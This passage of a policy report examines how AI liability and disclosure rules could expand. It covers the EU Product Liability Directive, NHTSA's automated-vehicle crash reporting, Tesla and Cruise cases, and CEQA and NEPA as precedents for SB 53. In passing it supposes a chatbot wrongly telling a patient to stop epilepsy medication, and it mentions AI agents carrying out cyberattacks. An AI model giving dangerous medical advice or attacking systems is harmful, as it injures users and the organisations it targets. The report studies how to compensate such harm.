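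The developer may object that its test methods are trade secrets. Under Article 9, the court must weigh the developer's interest in keeping them secret when it decides what to order. It can also protect secrets that the developer has to reveal, for example by limiting who reads the documents, blacking out passages or restricting access to hearings. The court can order the developer to present complex evidence in an understandable form, which, according to the preamble, may mean compiling a new document from existing records.

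If the developer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The woman must still show that the defect caused her injury, but other presumptions in Article 10 may help her.

| Provision | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage | Defect |
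| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| Article 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

A seizure is a typical result of wrongly telling someone to stop an epilepsy drug, so the court would probably presume the causal link under Article 10(3). The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that she had decided to stop taking the drug before she asked the chatbot, and it can request her records to prove this.

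If the developer discloses everything the court orders, the claimant has to prove the defect or rely on another presumption. Test results showing that the chatbot often gave dangerous advice in long conversations would be strong evidence. If the results are unclear, Article 10(4) may still help. Under the preamble, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

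The developer has two more serious defences. One is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough. An internal test that found the weakness would defeat this defence. Some countries restrict the defence, and Finland excludes it.

The developer's other argument is that the chatbot's advice was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. The woman would answer that her complaint is about software whose safeguards failed, rather than about one false sentence. If the court accepts her answer, a standard warning that the chatbot is no substitute for a doctor would not be enough to protect the developer from liability because,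 according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

If she wins, the developer pays for her material losses, such as medical costs and lost earnings, and for her pain as far as German law allows. The court could reduce the award if she was partly at fault. Member states must publish final judgments by their appeal courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. Later claimants could read the court's findings there, even if the underlying test records stay confidential.

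### Whether breaking an AI Act duty proves a defect

The presumption in Article 10(2)(b) could be the closest link between the AI Act and compensation, because courts would presume that a product was defective if it breached the Act. The presumption applies only to breaches of "mandatory product safety requirements" intended to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the duties on general-purpose models count as such requirements.

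The duty to keep a technical file is a weak candidate. It requires a developer to document the model but doesn't set a level of safety, and a chatbot can be safe even if its file is incomplete. A claimant could reply that, under the preamble, a product counts as non-compliant if it lacks legally required means of logging information about its operation. But those means of logging are part of the product, while the technical file only describes it.

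The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks looks more like a safety requirement. A claimant would argue that it protects public health and therefore the people who use the model. A developer would answer that the duty concerns large-scale harm, not one patient's injury, and regulates the company's conduct rather than the product. The developer's reading seems stronger for an isolated injury, but less convincing if the same fault had hurt thousands of users. Breaking a commitment in the Code of Practice is weaker evidence still, because the code is voluntary and a developer can comply with the law by other means.

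The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses fit the wording better, because they govern the design of particular systems and include automatic logging. The EU has delayed these requirements to 2027 and 2028, which also delays the clearest way for a breach of the Act to lead to a presumption of defect. The new ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent is a plausible exception. It applies from December 2026 and requires some providers to build in reasonable safeguards, so a victim with medically recognised psychological harm might argue that breaching it triggers the presumption.

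National laws may also differ on the presumption for difficult cases. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to invoke. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether it allows the proposed wording.

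### Whether fuller records help or hurt a developer

The argument for court-ordered disclosure is that an injured person can't see how an AI product works or what its maker's tests found. Without the maker's records, someone with a right to compensation could struggle to prove their claim in a complex case. The preamble gives this imbalance of information as the reason for both the disclosure rules and the presumptions.

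Each additional test a developer runs creates another document that a claimant might obtain. Reed Smith advises companies to review how long they keep documents and to protect privileged legal analysis. It warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. An engineer's candid email to the legal department about a failed test could therefore end up in court. Covington (2025), another law firm, expects the directive to lead to more claims.

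But keeping fewer records is a risky response. A developer can't lawfully omit the test results that the AI Act requires, and if it withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. Developers still have some incentive to avoid optional tests, because a test that was never run produces no results to disclose. But even without those results, the claimant may benefit from the presumption for difficult cases, and the developer would need its own evidence to rebut it. Good records can also show that the product was safe or that something else caused the injury. The directive therefore gives developers less reason to withhold evidence or avoid creating it than a system in which the claimant loses when evidence is missing.

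The Commission proposed the new liability rules in 2022, before the AI Act was law, and legislators deliberately connected safety rules to compensation. The directive is therefore also weak evidence that a seemingly modest disclosure law grew into a liability regime. Developers may think the combined burden is too heavy, but they could have read both laws before the duties on general-purpose models took effect.

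### The liability law the EU abandoned

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as job applicants rejected by a discriminatory hiring tool.

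The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Together with the delay to the rules for high-risk uses, the withdrawal meant that the EU was mostly loosening its plans for AI regulation before the summer of 2026.

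The attacks by AI agents reopened the argument, and in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development, where the Product Liability Directive offers little help. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules, some of which were not yet in force. Regulators can fine a developer under the AI Act for failing to manage risks, but the fine does not compensate an organisation that the developer's model has hacked.

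## Crash reports for automated and driver-assistance vehicles

The longest-running American requirement to report AI incidents applies to cars. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. The reports have helped the agency investigate particular products, including Tesla's Autopilot, which Tesla recalled in December 2023. But in more than five years NHTSA has issued no general safety standard for automated driving, and in 2025 it loosened the reporting requirement.

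### Who reports and what the public sees

The duty to report these crashes comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms, ride-hailing services and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Federal law already let NHTSA order "any person" to file reports about vehicle safety, so the agency did not need to write a new regulation first.

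The order covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed at the same time while the driver stays fully engaged. It also covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. NHTSA already collected early-warning reports on vehicle defects, but they suited neither technology. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that carmakers filed these reports only once a quarter, left out deaths unless someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automation.

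NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, requires a company to report a sufficiently serious crash if the vehicle's automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if only through a news story or an unproven claim in a lawsuit. The order warns of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

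NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal details. A company can ask to keep only three items confidential: the version of its automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative matters most because the company uses it to explain what the vehicle did. The company has to mark the specific passages it considers secret, but the public may still learn that a crash happened without learning why. Statutes keep some other industries' safety reports out of court, but nothing in the order does the same for these reports.

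### The 2025 relaxation

The first amendment, in August 2021, changed little of substance. The second took effect in May 2023 and included some changes that the industry had originally sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Some people expected President Trump to scrap the order when he returned to office in 2025, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley. NHTSA instead kept the order and reduced what companies had to file, starting 16 June 2025.

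| Event | Rules from May 2023 | Rules since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | Report within five days for automated driving; no report for Level 2 |
| Lesser crash, automated driving only | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
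| Month with no crashes | Company confirms it has nothing to report | No report |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA conceded that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly notable crash. NHTSA now expects 9,574 reports a year and estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. The labour would cost about $2.4 million, or about $22,000 for each of the roughly 110 companies covered.

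Carmakers dispute the estimate. Their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects that NHTSA counts the reports companies file but ignores the crashes they must review to find the reportable ones. The Alliance also points out that the order covers far more cars than it used to. Level 2 features were in just over a quarter of cars from the 2021 model year, and by 2025 roughly half of new vehicles offered a hands-on version. A disclosure mandate can therefore require more work as a technology spreads, even while the government is trimming the requirements.

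In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) records 14 public comments, four of them from one person. Most supported an extension. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would make the reporting duty harder to repeal but would still be a disclosure requirement.

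### What the reports contributed to the Autopilot recall

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA began investigating it on 13 August 2021, about six weeks after issuing the order. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency did so because of an accumulation of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA can have learned of few of those crashes from the new reports, because the order was so recent.

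The crash reports became much more important later. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers the 956 crashes that investigators eventually examined. The agency reviewed 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using onboard video, data recorders and vehicle logs. It gathered the other 510, from the following year, through the Standing General Order.

| Finding | Detailed review | Crashes gathered through the order | Total |
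|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Car lost grip and left its lane | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside, for example because another driver was at fault | 195 | 294 | 489 |
| All crashes | 446 | 510 | 956 |

The order thus supplied reports of at least 216 of the 467 relevant crashes, or 46%. The true share may be higher, because some crashes in the detailed review happened after June 2021 and Tesla may have reported those under the order too. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), attributes 421 of the 467 to reports under the order or to the media, without separating the two. Only 12 appeared in drivers' complaints to the agency and 10 in the older early-warning reports, so without the order NHTSA would probably have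 known of far fewer crashes.

The strongest evidence about what had gone wrong came from the detailed review rather than the order. In that review, investigators could measure how long a hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of them an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Drivers braked less than a second before impact, or not at all, in 82% of the 135 incidents for which investigators could identify their response. A second review, of the crashes gathered through the order, reached similar conclusions, but it relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, with video and logs for only some of the crashes.

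NHTSA also questioned other carmakers and tested vehicles itself, which let it compare Tesla with its competitors in a way that crash reports could not. It found that when drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned off its automatic steering, while competing systems paused and resumed. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

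After several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023. It conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised better warnings. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

Tesla would probably have had to recall Autopilot even without the Standing General Order, since NHTSA's investigation began with crashes it mostly knew about already, and its detailed review could support the defect finding alone. But the reports filed under the order showed that the pattern was continuing, and may have made the finding harder to resist. The danger was real, as 13 of the 467 crashes were fatal and killed 14 people. Federal law already required carmakers to recall vehicles with safety defects, so the reports helped NHTSA enforce an existing rule rather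 than create a new one.

Crashes can lead to a recall more quickly when the fleet is small. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. By August Avride had recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could make them change lanes without yielding. Avride must report crashes under the order, so its own reports probably alerted NHTSA to many of them.

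### Five years without a general standard

NHTSA has moved slowly on rules that would apply to every automated vehicle. In January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended, it proposed a programme that would have let companies volunteer for closer federal oversight. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On the same day, it proposed loosening brake standards written for human drivers, which would help Tesla sell a robotaxi without a brake pedal.

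NHTSA may still issue a general standard. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure their performance. He hoped to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will start by asking the public how to assess these vehicles.

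Such a standard would be a substantive rule following a disclosure mandate, but the mandate seems to have contributed little to it so far. Claims Journal links the effort to Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses, and Morrison has complained about self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The order requires no report when a car does these things without hitting anything. In May, NHTSA had declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra work for companies.

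Manufacturers also have reasons to want a standard. Morrison said it should let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants data from automated vehicles to be used to develop a federal framework that would allow their deployment. A company that cannot tell in advance whether regulators will call its product defective may prefer a clear test even if it is demanding.

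### The Benavides verdict

The reporting duty contributed little to Tesla's largest courtroom defeat over Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

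In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order two years after the crash, so Tesla had no duty to report it. The jury heard what Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said about autonomous driving over the years. *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict* (Hawkins) reports that Tesla later argued the judge should have excluded those remarks. The two sides also fought over crash evidence that Tesla had failed to produce. *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (Value the Markets) reports that Tesla, when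 shown the evidence, said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there. Tesla's main defence was that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day. Musk made his remarks voluntarily and the crash evidence came out through the lawsuit, so neither came from a disclosure mandate.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the case is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Five weeks after suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's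 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Tesla says that even if it loses the appeal, it will owe only $172 million, because both sides agreed before trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. The plaintiffs reply that the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, not just Tesla's $43 million share, so the $200 million in punitive damages would stand (Michigan Public, 2025).

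The reporting duty could be much more useful to someone injured in a later crash. Each report Tesla has filed shows that the company knew of an earlier crash, and the agency's published findings on Autopilot could help prove that Tesla had notice from April 2024 onwards. Unlike Benavides, lawsuits that depended on those documents would be examples of liability creep.

### Cruise and the price of an incomplete report

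Cruise, the robotaxi company whose investors sued over its public account of a crash, also paid penalties for what it left out of its reports to regulators. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise showed the agency a video of the whole incident the next day. But neither the written report it filed later that day nor its 11 October update mentioned the dragging. Cruise's 3 November report was the first to describe the dragging.

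Three authorities penalised Cruise over its account of the crash:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024. For at least two years, Cruise also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks.
- Federal prosecutors charged it with providing a false record to influence an investigation. Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors deferred the case.
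- California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports.

The fines total about $2.1 million, but the crash itself probably cost Cruise much more. California suspended its permit after regulators said its cars were a danger to the public, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. A complete report would have avoided the federal penalties, but it would not have made the car safer, and Cruise would probably still have had to recall its fleet. It is less clear whether Cruise would have kept its permit, because regulators' trust in a company can affect whether they let it keep operating.

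Cruise was penalized for omitting something NHTSA had already seen on video, but the form explicitly asked for "post-crash details", and the agency publishes the reports, so an omission can mislead people who never see the video. The case gives other companies a reason to write fuller reports. It does not support the fear that a candid report will be used against the company that files it, because Cruise's first two reports were not candid.

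Other companies have also had trouble complying with the order. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding that it had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports, even unintentional ones, can keep regulators from seeing a pattern for months.

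### Crash counts without miles driven

The industry's most persuasive objection is that the published figures can mislead readers. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million. The first company has five times as many crashes but one-fifth the crash rate per mile. NHTSA's data would show the crash counts but not the miles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the data cannot support valid comparisons or sound policy unless they are adjusted for miles driven or number of vehicles. The annual summaries of AI incidents due under SB 53 could mislead in the same way if they don't show how heavily companies use or test their models.

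NHTSA largely accepts the limitation. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism for spotting individual crashes that deserve a closer look, and says it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Requiring mileage data would increase the burden on companies, and the agency can ask for it once it opens an investigation.

This answer works well for defect investigations. A car that drives into a parked fire engine needs investigating no matter how many miles the rest of the fleet has driven. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA looked at how each crash happened instead of simply comparing crash rates. The answer is less useful for a newspaper reader or legislator who sees the monthly totals and concludes that the company with the most reports is the most dangerous.

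Adjusting for mileage alone would not make companies' crash counts comparable, because companies differ in how many of their crashes they detect. Tesla's cars can report a crash automatically, while most of the rival carmakers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. A company with better detection will therefore file more reports even if its cars are equally safe. But Tesla's system mostly registers crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Crash rates based on those signals, including the ones Tesla publishes, leave out most minor collisions.

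The Alliance's recommendations would not solve the problem it describes. It asks NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports, exclude minor damage, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds and allow five business days for reports, but it does not ask NHTSA to add mileage. Companies can supply mileage figures when they have to. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its miles every 90 days, broken down by zip code.

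## Environmental review in California, the comparison OpenAI chose

California's environmental review law has grown a great deal in more than fifty years, whereas five years of crash reports have not led to a general safety standard for automated vehicles. When Governor Ronald Reagan signed the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) in 1970, it required government agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. By the end of 1976, it also covered private projects that needed a permit and required agencies to reduce environmental harm where feasible. CEQA is an example of regulatory creep, but SB 53 lacks most of the features that made CEQA's growth so burdensome.

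OpenAI made the comparison in a letter to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear, and to spare them a liability regime that might drive them out. He warned that California might otherwise inadvertently create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". He didn't mention SB 53. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) said that CEQA had made housing much harder to build because people hadn't understood its wider effects. A month later, Albergotti presented the comparison as part of the industry's case against SB 53.

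### How a review works and how opponents use it

CEQA applies when a state or local agency carries out a project or has discretion over whether to approve one. It doesn't apply to permits that officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed conditions, and lawmakers have exempted many other kinds of project. For projects that CEQA does cover, the agency usually begins with a short study. If the project might still significantly affect the environment after any changes the developer has agreed to, the agency must prepare an environmental impact report before deciding whether to approve it.

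The 1970 law required these reports to cover the project's effects, the harm it could not avoid, ways to reduce the harm, alternatives, any irreversible changes, and the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity. Today's official checklist covers about twenty subjects, including noise, traffic, wildfire and how a place looks.

Opponents of a project can sue once an agency approves it. Anyone "beneficially interested" may do so, even without an environmental interest, according to the law firm Allen Matkins' *CEQA Reform on the Horizon* (2024). Another firm, Holland & Knight (2019), notes that plaintiffs can sue anonymously. LAist reports that labour unions and competing businesses use the law, as well as neighbours.

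A plaintiff can win by showing that the agency failed to study something it should have studied, without proving that the project would do serious harm. The court can then cancel the approval and order the agency to do the missing work. In a Fresno case, the California Court of Appeal ruled that the city had to repeat its whole review if it still wanted to approve a development, because it had done nothing about extra traffic at a congested freeway interchange.

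Opponents can therefore win by delay. *Reforming CEQA, part 2* (2026), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, says the strongest criticism of CEQA is that opponents can keep naming new effects and alternatives for the agency to study until the developer gives up.

CEQA lawsuits differ from the liability creep that AI companies fear. A CEQA plaintiff attacks what a report leaves out, so the safest response is to write more. If SB 53 worked the same way, developers would have reason to publish very long safety frameworks, not vague ones.

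### Two steps that changed the law

In 1971 a company called International Recreation got a permit to build 184 condominiums, a restaurant and shops at Mammoth Lakes, in a mountain county of 4,016 people. Local residents sued because the county had not prepared an environmental impact report. The law required local governments to prepare one for "any project they intend to carry out", but it didn't define "project". On an ordinary reading, this covered a road built by the county but not condominiums built by a company.

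California's Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to one. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, Mosk (1972) wrote for the majority that granting a permit is also something a county "carries out". He relied on the broad statements of purpose at the start of the act and on federal guidelines that treated private activity under a federal licence as a project. In dissent, Justice Raymond Sullivan argued that the legislature could easily have mentioned private projects if it had meant to include them. The majority expected most private projects, such as single houses and small businesses, to go ahead exactly as before.

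SB 53 also begins with broad findings, including one about developers "taking due care". Even if such findings impose no duty themselves, a court can rely on them to read a statute's duties more broadly, as Mosk did with the statement of purpose.

The second step began in a footnote to the same decision, where Mosk wrote that an agency "obviously" should not approve a project if it could reduce the harm or choose a feasible alternative. The 1970 act did not expressly require this. In 1976 the legislature made it a statutory duty, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court* (1978).

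CEQA has required more than disclosure since 1976, so calling it a disclosure law that got out of hand is roughly right only for the 1970 version. Under California's *Public Resources Code section 21081*, an agency can't approve a project with significant environmental effects until it has made findings on how to avoid or reduce each of them. It may still approve a project that would do unavoidable harm, but it has to explain why the benefits outweigh that harm.

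Judges started both changes, but legislators chose to keep them. Rossmann (1997), in *The 25-Year Legacy of Friends of Mammoth*, recalls that lawmakers responded to the decision by writing the wider meaning of "project" into the statute, with a four-month exemption to ease the transition. Rossmann clerked at the court and later represented Inyo County in its own CEQA case, so he admires the decision, but his account still shows that legislators declined an early chance to reverse it.

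Courts have sometimes limited what the law requires. In 1978 an appeals court let Los Angeles approve 94 homes in the Santa Monica Mountains, although the city's report had identified a 63-home plan as better for the environment. The judges decided that the city had reduced the damage enough by other means. Holland & Knight's *CEQA Lawsuits Remain a Roadblock to Housing in California* quotes Jennifer Hernandez, a land-use lawyer, who says judges have more often invented requirements that are not in the statute, its guidelines or any earlier case.

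The Inyo County case shows what such a law can achieve and how long it can take. The county sued in 1972 over the groundwater that Los Angeles was pumping from the Owens Valley. Courts ordered the city to prepare a report, reviewed whether it was adequate, and rejected two versions. Rossmann describes the review of adequacy as a first. The courts' supervision lasted until 1997. By then Los Angeles had agreed to manage the water jointly with the county and to restore flow to the Owens River for the first time since 1913. The pumping was a public project that the 1970 act plainly covered, so the city's burden did not depend on the wider reading of the act in *Friends of Mammoth*.

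### Why studies of the lawsuits disagree

The best-known figures on CEQA lawsuits come from Holland & Knight, whose studies Hernandez has led. *In the Name of the Environment*, which covers suits from 2010 to 2012, found that 80% of suits against construction projects targeted infill, meaning development on unused or underused land in built-up areas. In that period, 23% of suits targeted housing, compared with 25% in 2013–2015. *California Getting in Its Own Way* (Hernandez 2019) put housing's share at 60% for 2018.

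The jump from 25% to 60% is partly due to a change in how the firm counted. The 2018 figure is a share of suits against construction projects, while the earlier figures are shares of all CEQA suits, which also challenge things like plans and regulations. Housing may well have become a more common target, but these figures can't show by how much.

None of these percentages shows how likely a project is to end up in court. Suppose agencies review 20,000 building projects in a year and opponents challenge 200 of them in court, including 120 housing projects. Then 60% of the lawsuits would target housing, but only 1% of projects would face a lawsuit. Both figures would be correct, so a critic of CEQA could cite the first and a defender the second.

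Researchers can also reach different totals because they use different sources. A count based only on published appeals court opinions would have missed about 95% of the suits in the 2010–2012 study.

Even a complete count would miss much of the harm. Holland & Knight reports that lenders won't fund a project while a suit is pending, so a developer who wins in court can still be delayed for years. Other developers may settle, shrink their plans or never apply. But high land prices, zoning and construction costs also stop projects, so it is hard to tell which projects CEQA prevented. Hernandez herself says the law isn't the only obstacle to solving the housing crisis.

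The same dispute arose over a 2024 report by the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, which proposed limiting who can sue under CEQA and exempting infill housing. Ganata and Carstens (2024), in *Little Hoover Commission’s Recommendations Undermine Fundamental CEQA Protections*, objected that a fact-finding body should rely on verifiable data. *Little Hoover Commission Releases Flawed CEQA Report* criticizes the commission for drawing on only a couple of the experts who had testified. Defenders also value the law for the problems it catches. Legal Planet's *Reforming CEQA Part 1* (2026) says most regulation deals poorly with cumulative harm, such as exposure to several pollutants at once.

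### The exemptions of 2025

For decades lawmakers responded to complaints about CEQA with individual exemptions, such as one for affordable housing on church land. Broader changes failed, including a 2013 reform bill by former state senator Darrell Steinberg, who jokingly called it the "How to Make No Friends Act". Groups that sue under CEQA gain bargaining power from it, so they have a reason to defend it. This is a version of Volokh's point that a law can shift political power, except that here the law gave more people a stake in keeping it.

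On 30 June 2025, Newsom signed AB 130 and SB 131, which together made the largest cut to CEQA in California's history. The two bills exempted most urban infill housing, along with high-speed rail, wildfire prevention work and advanced manufacturing in industrial areas. Lehane sent his warning about CEQA only six weeks later. Beveridge & Diamond's *CEQA Reforms* describes further changes later that year, including another streamlining law, SB 71.

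This kind of growth can therefore be reversed, but in California the reversal took a severe housing shortage and came 53 years after the *Friends of Mammoth* decision. A reversal that slow would do little for an AI developer, whose model can become obsolete within a year. It is also partial, because projects outside the exempt categories still need a review and face the same lawsuits.

### The federal law that requires only a report

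The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, took effect in January 1970 and served as the model for CEQA. Federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve a project with significant effects. NEPA doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option or reduce the harm, so it is a better test than CEQA of how a pure disclosure law develops.

Federal environmental review also expanded, but in only one way. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that judges could review whether agencies had complied with the law, although historians still debate whether Congress had expected this. Congress had also given little guidance on what an environmental impact statement must contain. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which favours limited regulation, judges filled the gap with a vast body of their own rules on how much analysis was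 enough.

The Supreme Court repeatedly tried to stop lower courts from demanding more paperwork, but its rulings did not stop them. It has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenger, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Rossmann, who regrets this record, had counted 15 losses for challengers in 15 cases by 1997. The justices did preserve NEPA's central limit, that an agency may approve a harmful project once it has described the harm.

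The issue reached the Supreme Court in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. Seven counties wanted the line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, and the federal board that approves railways wrote more than 3,600 pages on its effects before approving it. In 2023 an appeal court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling and refining that might follow. When the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025, almost three and a half years after the board's approval, construction had not begun.

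All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, wrote for five of them that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak". He told judges to defer to agencies on what a statement covers and how detailed it is. He also made it harder for a flawed statement to stop a project, because a court need not cancel the approval unless the agency might have decided differently with better analysis.

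Kavanaugh blamed intrusive rulings for delays, higher costs and ever longer statements by agencies afraid of being sued. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) disputes how common the problem is, citing a study that found opponents litigated only one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013. Agencies also win most cases. Both accounts could be true, because a rare lawsuit that can halt a large project may still influence how agencies write every report. It is uncertain how far lower courts will now defer to agencies.

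In 2023, two years before the ruling, Congress generally limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages and gave agencies two years to finish them. As in California, lawmakers took about half a century to set limits that they could have written into the original act.

### What SB 53 shares with these laws

The table compares the three laws on the features that matter most for creep.

| | CEQA | NEPA | SB 53 |
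|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue over the paperwork | Almost anyone with an interest in the decision | Affected parties, such as counties and environmental groups | Only the state attorney general can seek the law's penalties |
| Must the project wait for approval? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must anyone reduce the harm? | Yes, where feasible | No | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises |
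| Who judges whether a document is adequate | The agency, then a court if someone sues | The agency, then a court that should largely defer to it | No official approves it; a court may rule if the attorney general sues |

NEPA shows that a disclosure law can become a serious burden without a duty to reduce harm. It grew more burdensome because private opponents could sue, judges decided whether the report was good enough, and the project could not safely go ahead until they ruled. CEQA had the same three features. Its duty to reduce harm also made it stricter in substance, and *Friends of Mammoth* multiplied the number of projects it covered.

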